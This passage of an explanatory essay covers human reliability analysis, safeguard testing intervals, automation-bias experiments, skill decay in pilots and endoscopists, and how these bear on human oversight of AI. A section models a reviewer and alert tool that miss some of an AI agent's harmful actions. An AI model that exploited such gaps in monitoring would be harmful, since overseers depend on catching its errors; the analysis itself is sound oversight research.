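Even so, analysts using the same method could treat the same problem very differently. In one US scenario, the crews saw a misleading reading of emergency water flow. One SPAR-H team counted this as complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5, while the other counted it as a display fault, which has a maximum of 50. The NRC considered both choices reasonable.

Spending more time on an analysis did not guarantee more accurate estimates. Two teams used ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), a method in which analysts develop detailed accounts of how a crew might fail. One team spent 250 hours on its analysis and the other 90. The first team's estimates were nearly ten times lower, but both teams were too optimistic about the two hardest tasks.

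### Are rankings more reliable than the numbers?

Defenders of human reliability analysis can accept that its absolute values are uncertain and still argue that its rankings are useful. If the base probability of a failed diagnosis should be 0.03 instead of 0.01, every diagnosis becomes about three times as likely to fail, but the order of the tasks hardly changes. A manager needs only that order to decide which emergency to train for first.

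The two studies only partly support this defence. In the international study, the teams' pooled estimates put the hardest burst-tube tasks in the right order, but individual teams often got the order wrong. In the US study, the SPAR-H team with the more detailed account of what could go wrong gave similar probabilities to easy and hard tasks. A badly chosen multiplier can change a ranking, even though a wrong base value does not. Analysts may also fail to notice a wrong ranking. One ATHEANA team expected one task to be harder than another, then changed its mind when its calculation gave the opposite order.

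Rankings also cannot show that a system meets a numerical limit, such as one in a billion for airliners. If competent analysts' estimates can differ by a factor of 10 or more, the FAA has good reason to leave the mistakes of crews and mechanics out of that figure.

The NRC has since developed a method called IDHEAS, partly to reduce the differences between analysts. Analysts using a version with its own software consider how people might fail at detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision or coordinating with other teams. A more structured method may lead analysts to agree more often, but further comparison with real crews is needed to show whether they are right.

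### Repairs and spare parts

Machines break often enough for engineers to count the failures, so estimates for equipment usually have a firmer basis than estimates for people. To see how much the supply of parts matters, engineers can split the downtime in the availability formula into repair time and waiting time:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time + wait for parts)

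If a machine runs for 100 hours between failures and takes 5 hours to repair, its availability is 100/105, or 95%. If the mechanics also have to wait 95 hours for a part, availability falls to 100/200, or 50%. Halving the repair time would then raise it only to 50.6%, whereas keeping a spare part on the shelf would restore it to 95%. The operator and its suppliers largely control this downtime, while the designer controls how often the machine breaks.

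### Safeguards that fail unnoticed

The availability of a safeguard that rarely has to act depends mainly on how often someone tests it.

If a safeguard fails at an average rate λ and staff test it at intervals of τ, the chance that it fails during one interval is roughly λτ. On average the failure comes about halfway through the interval and the safeguard doesn't work for the remaining half, so it is out of service about λτ/2 of the time. The FAA's limit of 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures uses the whole interval instead of half, because the chance that a backup has failed is highest just before the next inspection.

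The approximation works well when tests are frequent. For longer intervals, engineers need the exact formula:

share of time dead = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

A safeguard that fails once in 24 months on average is not working about 2% of the time if it is tested monthly, and 21% of the time if it is tested yearly (the approximation would give 25%). A plant that moves from monthly to yearly tests therefore makes the safeguard about ten times as likely to have failed when it is needed.

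Both formulas hold only if every test finds every fault and staff repair it immediately. Suppose staff test the safeguard monthly, but the test detects only 90% of possible faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The safeguard is then dead about 23% of the time, slightly more than with a thorough test once a year, even though the plant's records would show all 120 monthly tests completed on schedule.

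### Why more maintenance is not always safer

Very frequent tests can also make a safeguard less available, because staff may have to switch it off to test it. If a test takes two hours, the share of time lost to tests is two hours divided by the interval between them. With monthly tests, the same safeguard is out of action about 2.3% of the time in total. With daily tests, it almost never has an undetected fault, but testing takes up a twelfth of each day and the total rises to 8.4%. The best interval in this example is about eleven days, which reduces the total to 1.5%. Each test also creates a risk that someone will leave the equipment in the wrong state, as happened with the two closed valves at Three Mile Island.

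Replacing a part early can make failure more likely, because many parts fail most often when they are new. Airlines once overhauled parts at fixed intervals because they assumed that most parts wear out with age. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, United Airlines engineers Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap identified six patterns in how the failure rates of aircraft parts changed with age. In the most common pattern, which covered 68% of the parts, the failure rate was highest when the part was new, then fell and stayed roughly level. Another 14% failed at a constant rate, and 7% had a low rate at first that soon rose to a steady level. Only the remaining 11% became clearly more likely to fail as they got older.

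For the other 89%, a fixed age limit would not have helped, and for many it would have done harm. Suppose a part fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour during its first 100 hours and 1 in 10,000 per hour after that. A part past its first 100 hours will cause about 0.1 failures in the next 1,000 hours. If mechanics replace the part every 1,000 hours, they can expect about 0.19 failures in each period, nearly twice as many, and they also pay for the new parts.

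Airlines acted on such findings. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled regular overhauls for 339 items, while the one for the later DC-10 scheduled them for seven. Nowlan and Heap still wanted mechanics to inspect parts for early signs of failure, test hidden functions, and set age limits for parts that do wear out. Their percentages are for airliner parts of that period, so engineers in other industries have to collect their own data before they follow the same policy.

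### Operators and upkeep in one calculation

Analysts can combine the estimates for people and equipment. Suppose a plant has a dangerous fault once every ten years. An automatic safeguard normally deals with it. If the safeguard isn't working, the crew has to diagnose the problem and act, so an accident happens only if both the safeguard and the crew fail.

With monthly tests and normal training, the safeguard is not working 2.05% of the time and the crew fails with a probability of 0.011. The expected accident rate is about one in 44,000 years. With yearly tests and poor training, the figures rise to 21.3% and 0.103, and the expected rate is about one in 460 years. The second plant's accident rate is almost a hundred times as high, even though both plants have the same design.

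Neither the 44,000-year estimate nor the 460-year estimate is very reliable, because analysts differ widely in how they judge crews. The ratio between them is more reliable because an error in SPAR-H's base values would largely cancel out, though the ratio still depends on the manual's multipliers for poor training. The example also shows why operators and maintenance should be assessed together. Either shortcoming alone makes an accident only about ten times as likely, but managers who cut one budget may well cut the other.

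### A reviewer overseeing an AI system

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent with a human reviewer. Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 10 would do harm. An alert tool sends risky actions to the reviewer, who stops 90% of the harmful ones. But the tool works only 90% of the time, and harmful actions go through unseen when it is down. Oversight therefore stops 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 harmful actions a month and misses 1.9. The *miss fraction*, the share of harmful actions that oversight fails to stop, is 19%.

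The company could hire a second reviewer. If the two were fully independent, they would together stop 99% of the errors they saw, and 1.09 errors a month would get through. Under THERP's high dependence, they would stop 94.5%, and about 1.5 would get through. Extra reviewers can't stop errors that the alert tool never shows them, so the company could instead keep one reviewer and maintain the tool so that it works 99% of the time. That would also let 1.09 errors through a month, the same as with two independent reviewers and fewer than in the more realistic case where the reviewers are dependent.

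Suppose the company installs a better model that makes 1 harmful error a month, and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches just 50% of errors. The miss fraction rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55%, so 0.55 errors a month get through, down from 1.9. These catch rates are invented, and only experiments can supply real ones.

More generally, the number of errors that pass is the number the model makes, E, multiplied by the miss fraction, m. A change from an old model to a new one lets more errors through only if:

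new m / old m > old E / new E

Weaker oversight outweighs the benefit of a better model only if the miss fraction grows by a larger factor than errors fall. Here errors fall by a factor of 10, while the miss fraction grows by a factor of 2.9.

In this example, the new model makes only 1 error in total, so fewer errors would pass than the original 1.9 even if the reviewer stopped catching any. A smaller improvement is riskier. If the new model makes 5 errors instead of 1 and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 50%, 2.75 errors pass, more than before.

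Companies with excellent oversight have the most to lose if it gets worse. Suppose oversight used to miss only 1% of errors. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, more will still get through than before once oversight misses more than 10% of them. The condition therefore gives qualified support to Bainbridge's worry about operators who lose practice. Their loss of skill matters most where they were very good to begin with and the new model is only slightly better.

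The condition does not account for how severe the errors are. In the original example, fewer errors get through, but the company is still worse off if the average one becomes more than about three and a half times as harmful.

The calculation also treats errors as separate events. An average of 0.55 errors a month comes to 33 in five years, but those could be 33 unrelated errors or one mistake that many copies of the model repeat in an afternoon. Errors may also coincide with failures of the alert tool, for example if one software update disrupts both. If half of the old model's 10 errors happened while the tool was down, the reviewer would see only 5 and stop 4.5, so 5.5 would pass instead of 1.9.

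A company that trusts a better model will probably use it more. If the new model's error rate per action and the miss fraction stay the same, the number of errors that pass grows in proportion to the number of actions. The new model's benefit disappears at about 34,500 actions a month. At 40,000 actions a month, 2.2 harmful errors pass, more than passed with the old model at 10,000.

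## Experiments on catching an automated system's errors

The reviewer's catch rates in that calculation are hypothetical, but psychologists have been measuring real ones for decades. In a typical experiment, people do a task with an automated aid that the researchers have set up to fail a few times. The researchers count how many failures the participants notice.

### Watching while doing something else

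Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simple simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

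After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency. The constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so good automation alone doesn't explain the effect.

When watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine was constant. This result qualifies Bainbridge's claim that people cannot keep watching a display where little happens, but it doesn't refute the claim, because each session lasted only half an hour. It does suggest that people often miss failures because they are attending to other work. An employee who supervises an AI agent while writing a report is in this harder condition, with attention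 divided between two tasks.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Researchers distinguish two errors that people make with automated aids. In an *omission error*, the aid fails to report a problem and the person misses it too. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment she worked on with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were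 always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

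Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The comparison with unaided students matters because people may miss what an aid misses for reasons other than trusting it too much. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide this variety of causes. For example, a person and a machine may find the same cases hard, so the person would have missed them anyway. That doesn't explain the misses here, because students without the aid noticed nearly all the same events.

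Even so, students with the aid did better overall, making about 11 errors in 100 events, compared with about 16 for those without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about modern cockpit design, which is more than an experiment with students on a basic simulator can support. The aid handled ordinary events well but made students worse at handling the rare ones it got wrong. In a real aircraft, whether the aid was worth using would depend on how dangerous those rare events were.

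The students let through about 6.4 of the aid's 12 errors, a measured miss fraction of 53%. As in the example of the AI reviewer, a better aid could have made up for weaker checking. With an aid that made only six errors, fewer errors would have gotten through even if the students had caught none.

### Why people follow wrong instructions

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

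Skitka then tested whether people ignore contrary evidence or simply don't look for it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engined airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources before they act.

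Her conclusion may be too simple. Everyone in this study received both readings and their reliabilities in writing, so nobody had to remember to look at a gauge. Later experiments with automated aids suggested that people can make the same error by checking only part of the available information, by discounting contrary evidence they have seen, or by looking at that evidence without taking it in. An employer can measure the first problem by recording which documents or readings an overseer opens. Such records would not reveal the other two, because the overseer did open the right page.

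### Professional pilots

Students in a laboratory might be careless in ways that professionals are not, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of airline-style "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computerised displays. In their experiment, published in 1998, the pilots flew scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. The researchers also made some pilots more accountable for their performance, to see whether they would check the automation more carefully.

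Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues did find that pilots who said they felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling the others that they are accountable would change little.

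The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. When they explained their decisions, they described cues they would have expected in such a situation. An overseer who sincerely reports checking an alarm against other instruments may therefore be wrong, so an investigator needs recordings as well as interviews.

### How much of the task the machine does

An aid that points out an abnormal reading automates less of the user's task than one that chooses the response. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues discuss how automating more of a task improves routine performance but makes people do worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

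The idea rests on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of the same researchers had helped to write. The meta-analysis divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, diagnose the patient, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug through a pump. The *degree of automation* is higher if the machine reaches a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

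The original experiments rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings to measure how consistently performance changed with the degree of automation, not by how much. For each experiment it calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. The average for routine performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. After a complete breakdown, when participants had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. Performance got worse with more automation in five of the nine, hardly changed in three and improved in one.

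The pattern was strongest where the machine went from only analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, plausibly because people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation and so are better prepared to take over. However, the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both.

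These experiments measured handover rather than error detection, because people knew that the automation had stopped. Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which expert operators performed realistic tasks in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The trade-off did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning, who wrote the paper, have also questioned whether the meta-analysis's ranking method can support conclusions about the effects of automation.

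Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. The null result is hard to interpret. Expert operators may know their plant well enough to take over from almost any automation, but the versions of the automation may also have been too similar, or the operators too few, to reveal a difference. Until someone repeats the test, the lumberjack effect is better established for novices on simple simulators than for professionals in complex plants.

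### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison of people and AI. It reviews 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, yielding 370 estimates. The review compares the combination with whichever did better alone.

That standard is stricter than asking whether AI helps its user. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, an AI system diagnoses 90%, and the doctor using the system gets 86%. The system has helped the doctor, but the combination fails the review's standard because the system alone would have diagnosed more cases correctly.

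On average, combinations of people and AI systems did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' own business school, reports that combinations often fell short on decision tasks but showed much more promise in creative work. The type of task may matter because someone editing a draft can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the rest. Someone deciding whether a scan shows cancer has to choose between two answers, and gains nothing from the AI system without a way to tell when it is right.

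Combinations of people and AI were also more likely to succeed when the people outperformed the AI system on their own, as MIT Sloan explains. A person who is better at the task can more often recognise a bad answer. As AI systems improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks, which is worrying for anyone who relies on human oversight. The review appeared in October 2024, so the systems in its experiments were weaker than current ones.

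An overseer who introduces several harmless errors but catches a fatal one lowers average accuracy while preventing a death. The review therefore does not show that companies should remove the overseer whenever the AI system is more accurate alone. A company could keep the overseer but limit overrides to cases where a mistake would be serious.

### Expertise in the task

Giving oversight to the most experienced people may not be enough to catch an automated system's errors. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong AI recommendations about mammograms. Experience helped a little, because less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the recommendations, but the wrong advice significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy at every level of experience. Among pilots, researchers have found that those with more experience are more susceptible to omission errors than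 those with less.

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because expertise helps someone judge the evidence only after they have looked at it. In Skitka's first experiment, students with a few minutes of practice and no aid noticed 97% of the critical events. Students with an aid missed 41% of them. They had the same practice and could read the gauges just as well, so more skill at reading gauges would not have helped them much.

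Expertise should matter more when the error is hard to recognise, as it often is on a mammogram. Checking only helps if the radiologist knows what a tumour looks like. An organisation choosing overseers for an AI system therefore needs to know whether its people miss errors because they don't check or because they can't recognise them. It could find out by giving them some of the same cases without the system's answer.

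### Knowledge of the aid's faults

General warnings had little effect. Every student with the aid in Skitka's experiments knew that it could be wrong, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. In another experiment, Skitka tested three remedies on 144 students. Half of the crews had one member and half had two. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

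Only the training about the errors themselves clearly reduced how often crews followed wrong instructions. Crews with that training followed 43% of them, compared with 64% for crews who knew they could check and 55% for those who had to check. The prompt to verify had no effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 31% of the events that the aid did not announce.

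The training may have worked only on commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no alert. An AI system that approves a dangerous contract may therefore need different safeguards from one that fails to flag a dangerous clause, even if the same lawyer reviews both.

Having two people in a crew didn't help either. Both were responsible for monitoring, though the second also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. If one person misses 31% of the events, two people whose errors are independent should both miss only about 10%. The experiment was large enough to rule out an improvement of that size, but not a smaller one. THERP is meant to represent this kind of dependence between people's errors, which seems to have been high here.

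People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it can. In experiments on how automation bias develops, the aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes. Similarly, participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study were more alert when the routine's performance kept changing. Trainers could therefore let overseers make decisions with a faulty version of the system before they work with the real one. But the effect may fade after months of correct answers, and trainers can only demonstrate faults that someone has already found.

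### Motivation and time

Motivation is the hardest of these influences to judge because researchers can rarely create real stakes. The pilots did no better when researchers made them more accountable. In the imaginary engine-fire scenario, the students chose the same way whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Neither result shows that people would be equally careless if their own lives were at risk.

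Having fewer other tasks made a more obvious difference. People missed failures while steering and managing fuel, but similar people caught them very efficiently when they had nothing else to do. The aid did not seem to free any of that attention, since students who had one found the experiment just as difficult as those who did not and followed the moving target no better. A manager who expects an AI tool to free the time needed to supervise it should check that it does.

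### Rare failures

In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made 12 errors in about 67 minutes, or one every five or six minutes. Real systems often fail far less frequently. At the same pace of work, an aid that made one error in 10,000 events would fail about once every 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

If seeing failures makes people more careful, laboratory catch rates probably overstate how many errors overseers of very reliable systems catch. Low stakes and inexperienced participants could have the opposite effect, since a professional responsible for real patients may check more than a student earning course credit. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the results can't be adjusted for them. The 53% figure is good evidence that a warned and recently trained person can miss many errors, but it shouldn't be used in a safety calculation for a hospital or a power plant.

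A realistic experiment would be very expensive. Only the first failure surprises a participant, so each person provides only one useful observation. If failures occurred at a rate of one in 10,000, researchers would need nearly 9,000 hours of participants' time, or about three working weeks each, to watch 80 people encounter one failure apiece. If half of them caught it, the estimated catch rate would still be uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Three weeks would also be too short to measure skill loss that develops over months or years.

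## Studies of how operators lose and keep skill

Researchers who measure skill loss have to follow people for months or years, or compare what they could do before and after a change at work. There are several reasons operators can end up less capable than a system's designers assumed. They may lose a skill they rarely use. Newcomers who learn the job with an automated aid may never acquire the skill. Or the job may change so that what an operator knows is no longer enough to supervise the machine. An employer needs to know which of these has happened, because refresher training can only restore a skill that someone once had.

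### How quickly unused skills decay

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles, most of them about people who learned a task, stopped practising and took a test later. Because the tests were scored differently, the paper expressed the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person returning to a task scored lower than about 83% of people had at the end of training.

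The loss was larger for cognitive tasks, which depend on perception, problem solving and decision-making, than for physical ones (1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay in tasks with greater cognitive demands. Overseeing an AI system is almost entirely cognitive work.

Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice. Their results are much less useful for predicting when the loss happens:

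| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 1 year | 3 | 1.27 |

After the first day, skill loss shows almost no trend. People don't regain skill between the second week and the second month, but the studies in each row used different tasks, so easy tasks tested after two months can show less loss than hard ones tested after two weeks. Half of the results come from gaps in practice of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratories.

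*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, gives a better estimate of how quickly people lose skills they don't use. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse, and speed fell by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

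These estimates cover only skills with a physical component, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, explains that reciting the steps of a procedure doesn't count, because someone can know a recipe by heart and still be unable to cook it. The estimates therefore exclude contract review by lawyers and most oversight of AI. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

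Overseers also differ from the people in these studies in that they keep working. A pilot with the autopilot on still sees the instruments and is supposed to follow what the aircraft is doing. These studies don't test whether watching is enough to preserve a skill.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All 16 had learned to fly by hand from the basic instruments, but only two still practised this even occasionally. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

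The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases when they flew by hand from the basic instruments, compared with 8% on autopilot. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases, compared with 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment had so few pilots that it could easily have missed a real one.

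The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

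Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument failures, then introduced the failures. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often failed to work out what. When one altimeter lagged, the five pilots who didn't check it against the others all left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

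This matches an older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. For an overseer, this is worse than the reverse, because a pilot who handles the controls smoothly can still fly to the wrong place.

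Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no record of how well the pilots had navigated ten years earlier, so the researchers had to infer that the skill had decayed. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing rare failures. Their job was also harder in the simulator than in normal flight, because the co-pilot had instructions not to point out problems.

Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots lose the skill of following a flight if they stop following it when automation is on. The correlations also fit a simpler explanation, that some pilots concentrated less on the day of the test.

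### Doctors before and after an AI aid

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

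Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such an aid in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the aid was on. The researchers compared only unaided examinations, from roughly the three months before the aid arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

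Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. But the researchers did not assign centres at random to receive the aid, and they had no comparison group of centres that carried on without it. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

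Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for the drop. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

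Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori answered several letters about the study in December 2025. Their reply appeared beside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that rigorous trials, which need careful control conditions and must allow for changes over time, must establish whether the effect is real.

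They also pointed out that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points compared with unaided examinations. If using the aid makes the same doctors worse without it, part of that difference comes from their decline. Suppose the unaided rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% during a trial, while the aided rate is 30.5%. The trial will report a gain of 8.1 points, but the aided rate is only 2.1 points higher than the detection rate before the aid arrived.

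If the drop is real, a change of habit seems a more likely cause than forgetting. The doctors never stopped doing unaided examinations, which made up 47% of those in the study's second period, and three months is a short time to forget something one has done for 27 years. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which the reply cites, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when they used an AI aid. Someone who gets used to waiting for the computer's marks may search less thoroughly when there are none.

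### A second colonoscopy study

If the cause is habit, the effect should fade once the aid is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested this at three Norwegian clinics (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI aid, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

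For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the aid and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them got worse and three got better. The confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so the study can't exclude a modest loss, but it does exclude a reduction in the odds as large as the Polish estimate, at least for polyps of this size.

The two studies counted different things. The Polish doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. If they were mainly missing very small growths, the Norwegian measure would not have detected the same problem. Pedersen and colleagues also measured performance after the aid had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did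 not decline, although the doctors' ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss.

The Norwegian study is therefore not a direct replication, and Mori worked on both studies. Together, they make lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish result did alone. They don't settle whether doctors who still use AI on some days search less carefully on days without it. A hospital would depend on such doctors if its AI failed during a shift.

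### Learning a job with the aid already there

Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying depends on how the pilots first learned, so it may not apply to future pilots if they get less practice in basic flying during training. Bainbridge had the same worry about process plants.

The Norwegian study included seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had the aid and 39.5% while they used it. After it was removed, the figure was 36.3%, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were almost the same as at the start. That estimate does not adjust for differences between patients, who were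 older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences are associated with finding more polyps.

The aid therefore improved these doctors' results without measurably improving their own skill. A supervisor who saw only the 39.5% might have concluded that they were learning quickly. By the final phase, an average of nearly two years had passed since their first examination in the study, long enough for a trainee to improve through ordinary practice. The aid may have prevented that improvement, but the study can't show this without a comparison group that trained unaided for the same period.

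Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. In a retrospective comparison of six doctors, they reported that those who had trained with an AI aid later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without one. An aid could plausibly teach beginners what a polyp looks like by pointing it out as it appears. But with only six doctors, one unusually good or bad doctor could account for the difference.

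In their letter about the Polish study, two other doctors, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, worried that trainees would learn to look for the computer's marks instead of for polyps. They were particularly concerned about sessile serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and that some aids do little to help doctors find. If a trainee depends on such an aid, the hospital could end up with two checks that miss the same growths.

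### When the old skill is no longer enough

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not always harmful. They describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. A doctor with an AI aid may spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera covers the whole bowel, or on deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the aid is missing, degraded or wrong.

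This is a sensible way to think about training, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say the Polish study shows such reallocation already happening. Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found, not where they directed their attention. The doctors may have become better at something else, or just worse at finding adenomas.

An operator's job can also become harder without any loss of skill. An AI system may improve until even a fully competent person cannot recognise its remaining mistakes. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly, while the leading AI model in 2026 scores about 94%. If an expert overruled that model every time they disagreed, the final answers would be right only about 65% of the time. Refresher courses in science would not solve this problem, because the expert may not have forgotten anything. To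 oversee the model, the expert needs some way to check its answers other than working them out again.

### Does better AI steadily weaken its overseers?

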